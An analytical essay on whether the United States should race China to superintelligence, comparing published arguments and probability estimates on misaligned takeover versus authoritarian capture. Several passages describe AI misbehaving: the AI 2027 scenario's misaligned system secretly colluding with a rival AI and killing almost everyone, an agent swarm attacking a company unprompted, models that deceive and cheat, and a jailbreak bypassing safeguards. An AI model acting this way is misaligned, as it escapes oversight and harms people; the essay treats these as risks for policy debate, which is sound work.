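*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and mainly concerned with survival. It argues that anyone who believes this should expect a race to be disastrous.

A race to superintelligence could lead to war. If an American superintelligence could cancel out China's nuclear weapons, China would have good reason to stop the project before completion, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to avoid this danger. China might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then America has nobody to race. America might hide its progress, which is hard with a project that large. Or China might expect to win, but then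 the race is so close that neither side can spare any time for safety. Better security against theft would not remove the danger, because China would have more reason to attack if it could not steal the technology.

In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that the greatest risks come from "a tight race". Katzke and Futerman agree, but they argue that the comfortable lead he wants instead would provoke China to attack. His plan therefore depends on China tolerating a lead long enough for safety work.

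The second danger is losing control of the system. This would be catastrophic if the system could defeat every army, and Katzke and Futerman think that a system this powerful would also make losing control more likely. Rivals could match or interrupt a gradual advance, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap, which leaves the least time to invent new methods of control. Finally, a few people who could overpower every foreign state could presumably overpower their own, which would destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

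### How far the trap reaches

This is a strong reply to anyone who counts the advantage of a superintelligence and leaves out its dangers. But it does not show that racing is inconsistent, because someone can accept all three dangers and still think losing to China would be worse. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so they can't say how large the dangers are compared with the advantage.

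Katzke and Futerman give an example in which America is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If America holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. They say that a state concerned only with its own survival would count these outcomes as equally bad, and would therefore go ahead.

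The answer depends on how bad capture would be. Suppose the whole 20% is the probability of Chinese dominance, and a future under the Party keeps half the value of a democratic one. Holding back then has an expected loss of 0.20 × 0.5, or 0.10, the same as building. If the captured future keeps more than half the value of a democratic one, America should wait. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. They say their argument does not need his view, but that is true only if both countries can be persuaded to hold back.

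Most of their case is about how to get there. They describe a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers that neither builds a superintelligence, but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a shared race and 0 for holding back alone. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they say a treaty could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

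The threshold is low because racing alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back, and if it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs give a threshold of one in three. The true threshold depends on the chances of war and takeover, which Katzke and Futerman leave open. They give good reasons to think that a lone victory is worth less than supporters of racing suppose, but not that it is worth only a fifth as much as mutual restraint.

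Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also treat awareness too quickly. China may not be racing today and still start in two years. If America expects this, it has a reason to use those two years, even without a current rival. Aschenbrenner similarly expects China to become competitive once the Party "wakes up". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would answer that an American sprint may wake it up.

Among people who want to go fast, the trap applies only to those who expect a decisive military advantage. Someone who wants American companies to sell more AI than Chinese ones can ignore it, and Katzke and Futerman accept that kind of competition.

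### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, group the dangers of a race under three headings. One is being overtaken, the fear that usually motivates racing. They count it as a danger of racing because at most one country can win, that country might not be the United States, and an American sprint could draw China into a race they doubt it has entered.

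They are less confident than Katzke and Futerman that China would attack first. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over work that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and an obvious intelligence explosion might alarm a rival just as much. War could also start through misjudgement. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis over Taiwan expecting to win. This route to war seems more convincing because it does not require a government to deliberately start a war over a data centre.

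The paper argues that loss of control "could be far worse" than the other two risks because it could end in extinction. It also takes capture seriously, calling Aschenbrenner's fear of permanent totalitarian rule "reasonable" given what a superintelligence could do to coerce and manipulate people, but it questions whether China is racing and whether America could win without a war. The paper gives no probability for capture and no estimate of how much better than extinction capture would be, so it offers little to change the mind of a reader who thinks the two are about equally bad.

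### Putting a price on losing

Dung also co-authored *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which does compare the harm of losing a race with the harm of losing control. It models two states that each choose to race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1. A safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. If superintelligence is uncontrolled, both states lose C, which can be larger than 1. A winner that raced avoids catastrophe with probability s, set at 0.85, and a winner that paused always avoids it.

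If the rival pauses, pausing too is in a state's interest when

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

and if the rival races, pausing alone is in its interest when

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P − 1

P is the rival's chance of winning when both states do the same thing, and B measures how much racing helps against a state that has paused. For two evenly matched states, P is 0.5. If W is 1 and B is 1.5, as in one of the cases Roussel and colleagues examine, C must be at least 1.6 for a joint pause and 8.9 for a lone one.

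If uncontrolled superintelligence means extinction, these results can be rescaled so that extinction is 0 and victory is 1. A state should then join a pause if defeat is worth at least 61% as much as victory, and pause alone only if it is worth at least 90% as much. Someone who thinks life under the CCP would be nearly as bad as extinction should therefore favor continuing to race, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, even if China has stopped.

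The 15% is a judgement based on surveys, in which the median estimate for extinction is often around 5% and estimates for broader disasters are higher. Doubling it to 30% lowers the threshold for a joint pause to 37%, but raises the threshold for pausing alone above 95%, because in this model a state that cuts more corners also moves faster. The model favours pausing by assuming that a pause removes all the danger and that a state that pauses can still win.

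Even so, a joint pause is much easier to justify than a unilateral one, and Katzke and Futerman, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, mainly want restraint by both sides. Aschenbrenner would reply that a joint pause becomes unilateral as soon as China cheats.

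## Positions that give weight to both dangers

Some people want democracies to stay ahead of China and to use part of that lead to develop AI more slowly. The best-known advocate of this view is Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In January 2026 he dismissed any substantial slowdown, but by September he was asking the whole industry to slow down. If his fear of misalignment grew over those months while his fear of the CCP stayed the same, the change in his advice suggests that how much weight someone gives each danger affects what they recommend.

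### The position before September

In January Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of powerful AI. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that such systems almost emerge by themselves from enough data and computing power. He also argued that if every company in the democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, because AI is so valuable to them and nobody can enforce a deal.

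He already thought that the risk of misalignment was real and that the odds were good only if people acted carefully, though he believed people who considered disaster inevitable had mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He also saw room for a slight moderation in pace. Denying China advanced chips would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build AI more carefully while staying ahead. This did not satisfy people who wanted a halt. One response, *on the adolescence of technology*, objects that the world is on a path likely to kill everyone and that the responsible company offers only "a slight moderation".

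Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) is mostly about how the United States can get a lead over China in AI. It describes two versions of the year 2028. In the first, the United States has closed the loopholes in its export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, Chinese companies are only a few months behind. They have smuggled chips, rented computing power in foreign data centres and trained their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). The Chinese Communist Party uses the models for repression and hacking, and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries.

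Anthropic argues that a lead would also help with safety, because a close race discourages both precautions and regulation, and it considers Chinese developers less careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. A US government centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But these compliance rates are weak evidence that a Chinese superintelligence would be misaligned, because a model that will help a criminal isn't necessarily more likely to escape its developer's control.

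AI serves its owners in both scenarios, which differ mainly in how far ahead the American owners are. Neither includes a misaligned takeover. Anthropic wants a two-year lead to give democracies both time to set the rules for AI and leverage in talks with Beijing. It does not propose using the lead to go slower. Unlike Aschenbrenner, it also doubts that the contest will end with one side winning for good.

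In June, Amodei moved partway towards slowing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed that independent testers check the most capable models for four dangers, including loss of control, and that the government be able to block a dangerous release, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. He thought AI might soon need stricter rules if it came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, but he didn't want to write them before the danger was clear. He remained as firm on China as before, arguing that democracies should form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. A country three years behind in AI, he wrote, could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

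### What changed his mind

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says two things convinced him to ask for slower progress. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked. He fears that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could cause a catastrophe.

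The essay also gives a third reason, which he does not list with these two. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models then could barely act in the world. Studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

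His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
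3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, notes that the agreement in the third step ranges from a ban on using AI for biological weapons to a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and that Amodei calls the strongest version unlikely. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei's condition that, until there is such an agreement, any slowing must be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the CCP. If American companies slow down by more than that, Amodei expects Chinese projects to pull ahead and run the alignment risks that American companies had avoided. If those projects escaped the risks, they could dominate democracies militarily.

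Amodei repeated most of this in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first and that its benefits are great. He also believes that people can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He wants a law against "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds the next without human involvement or understanding. He still wants export controls, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says he backs three bills in Congress aimed at restraining China.

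The table compares his advice, and Anthropic's, over the year:

| 2026 | How fast to go | What to do about China |
|---|---|---|
| January | Slow down slightly at most | Deny it chips |
| May | Build a lead of 12 to 24 months | Tighten chip controls and stop distillation |
| June | Test the most capable models before release | Deny it chips through a coalition of democracies |
| September | Slow down, but by no more than the lead | Deny it chips, and seek agreements where possible |
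| November | Slow down, but do not pause | Keep the chip controls, and seek agreements on safety |

The last column hardly changes. In May, Anthropic called the prospect of the CCP leading in AI one of the greatest threats to a good outcome. In September, in a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He became somewhat more interested in talking to Beijing, and in November he applauded a new hotline for reporting AI incidents. But nothing in these texts suggests that he now thinks Chinese control would be less likely or less bad.

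### An imperfect test

Amodei's advice changed while his fear of authoritarian capture stayed the same, which supports the idea that someone's estimate of misalignment risk can determine how fast they want to develop superintelligence. Other things changed too, however, so this is a less clean test than it looks.

Amodei's position may have appeared to change partly because AI sped up while his preferred pace stayed the same. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes the AI safety writer Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking a car and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. Amodei likewise says that progress will still seem fast under his plan. Someone who always wanted to drive at 65 would have opposed braking in January and the rocket in September.

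He came to think both that the danger was greater and that researchers could do more about it during a delay than he had previously believed. His writings don't show how he would have responded to either change in his views alone.

The limit on his slowdown is also poor evidence of how much he fears capture, because the limit would exist without that fear. If America has a 12-month lead and delays for 18 months, researchers can make the American system safer during the first 12. In the next six, a Chinese project overtakes it and builds the dangerous system anyway, perhaps with less care, so the extra delay adds little or no safety. Even someone who thought rule by the CCP was no worse than rule by America would have a reason to stop waiting after 12 months. Fear of capture adds a further reason.

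Each month of American delay may also shorten the lead by less than a month. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. *America First* makes a similar suggestion about open models abroad, but calls it speculation. If each month of delay shortened the lead by only half a month, a 12-month lead would last through a two-year delay.

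### Two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes a decision about whether to give up a lead in AI development. In the autumn of 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds evidence that its most capable system, Agent-4, is misaligned. Agent-4 is doing much of the company's research, and a Chinese rival is about two months behind. A small committee of executives and officials has to choose between carrying on and slowing down, and the story follows each choice separately.

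In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. The successor seems helpful, and officials give it more and more power, partly because they fear China. But China's AI is misaligned too, and the two AIs make a secret deal, using an apparent peace between the countries as cover. In 2030, when the AIs no longer need people, they kill almost everyone.

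In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and eventually shuts it down. Researchers return to an older model and build successors whose reasoning people can read. Meanwhile, the American government gives OpenBrain most of its domestic competitors' computing power, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. China does not slow down, and it loses control of its system. The American superintelligence, which obeys the committee, negotiates with the Chinese one. Humanity survives, and the CCP eventually falls from power.

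In the race ending, the American lead gives the committee something to protect, but the extra few months save nobody because the country keeps trusting a misaligned AI. The slowdown ending depends heavily on both the lead and the transfer of computing power, since two months would probably not have been enough alone. If OpenBrain had started level with its rival and had no extra computing power, the misaligned Chinese system would probably have reached superintelligence first. Slowing down also works only because the researchers solve the alignment problem within months. If they had needed five years, this ending would have turned out much like the race ending.

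China loses control of its superintelligence in both endings of AI 2027, so authoritarian capture by the CCP happens in neither. The scenario therefore makes a strong case for checking whether an AI is misaligned before trusting it to develop the next one, but it offers little to someone whose main fear is a Chinese superintelligence that works as intended. It does include a milder version of that fear in the United States, since the slowdown ending leaves a handful of Americans with enormous power. Kokotajlo, Alexander and their co-authors were not recommending that ending as a plan.

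### OpenAI's stated ranking

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed with Amodei in September. In a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he said that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks and promised that the company would also admit independent evaluators. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

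Altman and Brockman explicitly prefer a world that never has a superintelligence to a world with one that nobody controls. This is notable because their company exists to build the technology, and they would be giving up all its benefits. But most people on the racing side could state the same preference. Aschenbrenner doesn't want a superintelligence that escapes either. He supports racing because he thinks the alternative is a Chinese superintelligence, which Altman and Brockman's comparison leaves out.

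A superintelligence that obeyed the CCP would still be under human control. Someone could therefore accept Altman and Brockman's ranking and consider authoritarian capture either worse than extinction or only slightly worse than an American victory. Their ranking also compares outcomes as certainties, while a developer has to choose between risks. An executive who would never surrender control on purpose might still accept a 10% chance of losing it, especially if he expected a rival to accept 20%.

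Amodei's promise to stop has a similar gap. He says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that people can build AI safely, but many risky projects can be done safely. His promise doesn't settle what Anthropic would do in the harder case, where safe development is possible but would take longer than the lead allows.

### Objections from people who want a halt

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026) argues that building up a lead in order to use it for safety work is racing under a nicer name. He is replying to Scott Alexander, who had criticised a strategy called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). Alexander wanted to keep "plan C" available as a fallback, in which the more safety-minded companies would build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, work on its safety, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals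 caught up. Buterin thinks this is "functionally" the same as the openly nationalist version, in which the good side hurries to build such AI before the bad side does.

He is right while the lead is being built. The plans differ only later, when one developer stops to work on safety and the other carries on. Until it is too late to choose another plan, outsiders have to trust that this difference exists. Alexander's defence is that plan C is not his first choice. Ben Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as saying that he would most like a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and after that a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. That answers the charge that he wants a race, but a company that prepares for plan C still has to move quickly while it hopes for something better.

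Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which one company shows that responsible practices are possible and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but admits that the strategy works better for the company in front, and that being in front accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and points out that on Amodei's own account a company can also set an example from second place. The criticism is fair, but how much it matters depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling back, which nobody has measured.

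The slowdown Anthropic offers also looks small beside the danger Amodei describes. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the company's two immediate measures: a delay of at least six weeks before it starts training its next model, and a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of models remain before humans lose control. The 14-day waits would then add up to 84 days. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 is no substitute for stopping.

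Amodei's proposed law would do much more. It would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days for each generation, which adds up to roughly 12 to 18 months over six generations. That is close to the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes America will reach, and longer than the "at least several months" it estimated in May. The actual delay would be shorter because companies could keep doing other research during each wait. Even so, the total explains why Amodei links slowing down to chip controls. On his assumptions, America can slow down as much as he wants without losing its lead only if it lengthens that lead first.

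Amodei will not adopt the longer wait alone, while Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should delay doing so whatever competitors do. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a middle course in which one company announces that it has stopped trying to make its models more capable, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts again if the others don't follow. The company would give up a limited part of its lead and would test whether rivals are willing to stop, which is better than assuming that they aren't. Irving acknowledges that this would be difficult because the company would have to judge its rivals' reactions from ambiguous evidence, which companies rarely act on.

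### The charge of contradiction

Bauschard sees a deeper contradiction in Amodei warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI will obey the Chinese state. He asks why we should assume that any government will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

A person can consistently give both possibilities some probability, and Amodei mentions both when he says that Chinese projects might either run into the alignment risks or avoid them. But the more careless he thinks Chinese developers are, the more his fear should shift from a superintelligence that obeys the CCP to one that obeys nobody. The second danger still gives him a reason to keep China from coming first, but it makes a joint slowdown more attractive, because the Party would have as much to lose from it as everyone else.

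Several critics think his demands work against each other in practice. Shultz accuses him of stoking a cold war with the country America most needs to work with on safety, and the Chinese researchers Stan quotes say he wants cooperation and containment at once. Anthropic answers that Beijing will negotiate more seriously with a country that is well ahead. That is possible, but the chip controls meant to produce that lead also give China a grievance and a reason to doubt American motives. Although the controls make a unilateral slowdown safer, they may make a joint one harder to negotiate. Whether they are justified depends largely on how likely a joint slowdown would have been without them.

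The critics also distrust Anthropic, whose chief executive proposed rules for how fast everyone could develop AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public at the time. A shared limit would protect its lead, and chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. Outside evaluators are meant to make such a plan trustworthy, but Vonk notes that Anthropic chooses them, writes their contract and may remove sensitive material from their reports, although it has promised not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Governments could address much of this by choosing the evaluators themselves.

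### Objections from people who want to race

People who favour racing reject even a slowdown that would keep America ahead. *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026), a Washington Post column, relies on an argument by Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril. Brose argues that when the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles, America could catch up by building more of them, but a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up, because the leader can use its better AI to build even better AI. He wants America to be as careful as possible without slowing down.

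Amodei could reply that America would not fall behind under his plan, because the slowdown would end before China caught up. But the mechanism Brose describes is the one that changed Amodei's mind. If AI now does much of the work of improving AI, people have less time to notice that a system has gone wrong, and a country that is overtaken has less chance of recovering. Faster progress therefore strengthens the arguments both for and against slowing down, and it is not obvious which it strengthens more. Amodei's essays give much more space to the effect on the argument for slowing.

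A slowdown limited by the lead also requires knowing how long the lead is. Anthropic calls the current estimates "necessarily uncertain". Companies keep their best models private, and a rival could suddenly gain months by stealing one. If America believes it is nine months ahead but is only four months ahead, a six-month delay would unintentionally put it behind. A cautious government would therefore use only part of its estimated lead. How much it kept in reserve would depend on whether it was more afraid of being overtaken or of building something it could not control.

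## Which advocates state their weights

None of the best-known advocates publishes all four estimates that a reader would need to check whether different weights explain the split over racing. These are the probability of misaligned takeover, the probability of authoritarian capture, how much racing or slowing would change each probability, and how bad capture would be compared with extinction. In the table, "blank" means that an advocate's main writings and interviews give no figure.

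| Advocate | Probability of misaligned takeover | Probability of authoritarian capture | Change each policy would make | How bad capture is compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Dario Amodei | 25% that AI goes "really, really badly", cause not specified | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70% that AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity | Blank | Blank | Blank |
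| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Blank; in words, catastrophe is "the most likely outcome" | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Scott Alexander | 20% that the first AIs able to eliminate humanity want to | Blank | Partial, for takeover only | Blank |
| Ryan Greenblatt | About 50% if developers make a small extra effort on safety | Blank | Partial, for takeover only | Blank |

Every entry for capture is blank, although Aschenbrenner and Amodei write about it at length. Four of the six rows have a number for takeover, but Amodei's and Kokotajlo's numbers may include other disasters.

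### Strong words without figures

Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote to Situational Awareness that superintelligence "might" let authoritarians dominate for billions of years, and in *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail* that they "could" use it to conquer the world. Either word could mean a probability of 2% or 60%. He also doesn't say whether a tyranny that long would be better or worse than extinction. He does call himself a strong optimist about solving the control problem, and says he has argued strongly against a pause.

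Amodei has given a number several times. In July 2023 he told Fortune (2023) that things would probably go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that two years later an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term, but gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of them going "really, really well".

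He did not say which outcomes the 25% covers. In January 2026 he wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, and named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. It would be odd to count a future under that kind of rule as going really well, so the 25% probably includes some authoritarian capture. But the split could be 20 points for AI takeover and 5 for capture, or the reverse, and the reverse would give much more reason to race.

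Amodei's later essays don't divide it up either. In September he wrote that refusing to build AI may simply place it in the hands of authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless, but he gave no odds for either danger. Anthropic's paper on 2028 gives the lead over China that the company wants, 12 to 24 months, but doesn't estimate how likely disaster is without one. Bauschard complains that Amodei's claim about the grave danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks what China would be leading in, by how much and for how long.

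Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* in 2024 that he put the probability of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. His scenario *AI 2027* doesn't indicate how likely he thinks capture is, since it happens in neither ending. Yudkowsky and Soares also leave their probability of capture unstated, but this matters less because they think a superintelligence is very unlikely to obey anyone, which implies a probability close to zero.

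Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Unusually, his estimates depend on what developers do. If developers spend about 5% more on safety than narrow commercial interest would justify, he thinks there is "maybe" a 50% chance of misaligned takeover. He has also published estimates for other levels of political will, but no matching set for authoritarian capture.

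When an advocate gives no figures, their weights can't reliably be inferred from their advice. Someone might reason that Aschenbrenner must think capture is very bad because he wants to race. But weights inferred this way will always seem to explain the advice, because they were derived from it. The same inference would also be wrong for Andreessen, who wants to race because he sees little danger of takeover.

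### Alexander's list

Scott Alexander comes closest to stating his weights. In June 2026, after someone had misinterpreted his views, he published a list of his probabilities in *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The post defines a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass that point will want to eliminate humans. He would raise that to 50% if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives encourage.

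If those first AIs don't want to eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential. The AIs might be partly misaligned or obey a regime with abhorrent values, or a bioweapon or nuclear war might strike before superintelligence arrives. Those cases make up 80% of the total, so the 30% comes to 24% overall. That leaves a 56% chance of avoiding both outcomes.

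Alexander doesn't give a separate number for either of the two outcomes central to the dispute. A misaligned takeover that humans survive belongs with partial misalignment in the 24%, so his probability of misaligned takeover is between 20% and 44%. His probability of capture is even harder to isolate, because the 24% also covers partial misalignment, bioweapons and war, and "a regime with abhorrent values" need not be the Chinese one. Most of what he writes under that heading is about an American company or a faction of the American government seizing power.

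His probability of capture could be higher than 24%, because he doesn't think every dictatorship would be a permanent disaster. Even if a coup succeeds, he thinks things "probably go fine". He argues that a dictator who is completely secure in a world of plenty has no reason to be brutal except sadism, and that most people aren't that sadistic. He adds that once people settle other stars, the speed of light will put most of them out of the dictator's reach. A Chinese superintelligence that ruled mildly might therefore count toward the 56%.

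Those remarks are the closest in the list to an estimate of how bad capture would be, and they suggest a high relative value. But they are about coups in general, and he finds a coup by a government scarier than one by a company. He never says whether the same reasoning applies to a party that already runs a surveillance state and may have aims beyond its own security.

### What the list implies about a pause

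Alexander also estimates the risks humanity would face during a 30-year pause. He gives a 5% chance that it destroys itself with bioweapons, 5% that it does so with nuclear weapons, and 5% that it declines into oblivion as society becomes too complex to manage. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 14%. He calls these "fake numbers" and says that together they are almost as high as his estimate of doom from AI.

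He still thinks the pause would probably be worth it, partly because it might not last 30 years, and he considers a five-year pause an easy choice. He also thinks a pause might lower the risk of lesser catastrophes "like dictatorship". He regards the comparison as fairly close, so the risk of dictatorship helps to decide it, yet it is the only item without a number. He counts that risk as a reason to slow down, whereas Aschenbrenner treats the same fear as a reason to race. Which of them is right depends on whether a pause makes dictatorship less or more likely, and giving its probability under each policy would at least show how far apart they are.

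He estimates that the risk of doom is 20 points lower with a really good alignment team that has years to work than with a mediocre one in a rush. He is much less optimistic about the pause itself. He puts the risk of doom a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below it if one is possible, and rounds both to 20%. Although he gives a good pause agreement a 40% chance, he doesn't cut his estimate to 12%, because he thinks pauses are likelier in worlds that would have gone well anyway, and because a pause mostly postpones the danger.

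He admits he may also be attached to 20% because it sounds neither too high nor too low. Other people who state their odds in public are presumably drawn to moderate-sounding numbers too, but few mention it.

### Why a Chinese win would be worse

The LessWrong discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* shows how people who worry about AI takeover think about capture when asked directly. The user faul_sname opened it by asking why, if governments may have to shut down profitable AI projects for everyone's good, anyone would bet on the United States rather than China to do it.

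One participant answered that people who fear a Chinese win mainly expect the far future to be much less valuable under Chinese control, and don't think an American win would make an AI takeover less likely. A second had heard the same person give both reasons to different audiences, and guessed that most people have some other reason and offer whichever they think will persuade the listener. The first replied that this did not match their experience. Two people's impressions can't show how common this habit is. But advocates who don't publish how much weight they give each reason can switch between them unnoticed, which is a fair argument for publishing the weights.

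Another participant cared somewhat more about a third consideration, that a longer American lead leaves more time for safety work without a treaty. They said the order of their reasons might change within six months.

The participant who gave the most precise answer attributed about two fifths of the badness of a Chinese win to a higher risk of misaligned takeover and three fifths to a worse future if no takeover happens. This participant was unsure how to count the danger of a close race, which is present whoever wins, because China is most likely to win when the race is close.

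A split like this is a ratio, so it leaves the size of both parts open. Let *a* be the probability of misaligned takeover if America wins, *c* the probability if China wins, and *v* the relative value of a future under the CCP. If takeover has a value of 0, a Chinese win is worse than an American one by

(c − a) + (1 − c) × (1 − v)

The first term is the added risk of takeover, and the second is the loss from a worse future that humans still control. The split makes the second term one and a half times the first. Suppose *a* is 20%. The relative value then depends on how much more dangerous a Chinese project would be:

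| Takeover risk if China wins | Relative value implied by the split |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.9 |
| 40% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.1 |

The same answer therefore fits both someone who thinks life under the CCP would be almost as good as life in a democratic future and someone who thinks it would be almost as bad as extinction, and one more number would be enough to distinguish them.

People in the rest of the thread give several other reasons for favoring American labs. Some expect these labs to spend more on alignment. Others say American whistleblowers and the free press make it more likely that the world would hear about a near miss. American safety advocates also have more influence over American companies, and one participant suspects that patriotism is part of the reason. That participant thought Aschenbrenner fears being enslaved by the CCP even if Chinese labs keep their AI under control, but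 hedged the claim with "I think" because his essays don't settle the point.

A further comment objects to the question itself, on the grounds that people rarely choose between American and Chinese superintelligence. More often, a policy changes whether China gets there 6 to 12 months after America or 3 to 6 months after. The relevant weight is then how much more likely capture becomes when the gap shrinks by a few months, which is much harder to estimate than how bad it would be if China won.

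### Older forecasts of permanent dictatorship

A few people put numbers on lock-in before the present race began. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. His estimate dropped to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and rose to 25% if it fell to one.

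Caplan was worried about technologies such as genetic screening, which a state might use to breed obedience, rather than about superintelligence. His 5% covers a thousand years, and spread evenly it would come to about one chance in 2,000 per decade, so it isn't comparable to a forecast about AI in the next few years. His method is more useful than his number because he named the condition he thought mattered most and gave a probability with and without it. No advocate in the table has done this for capture.

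The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century by source, with 1 in 10 for unaligned AI. Ord discussed permanent dystopia as a serious possibility but gave it no separate estimate. It seems to belong in his category of other man-made risks, which he put at 1 in 50. Even if dystopia accounted for that whole category, his estimate for it would be a fifth of his estimate for unaligned AI, and a Chinese dictatorship would be only one form of dystopia.

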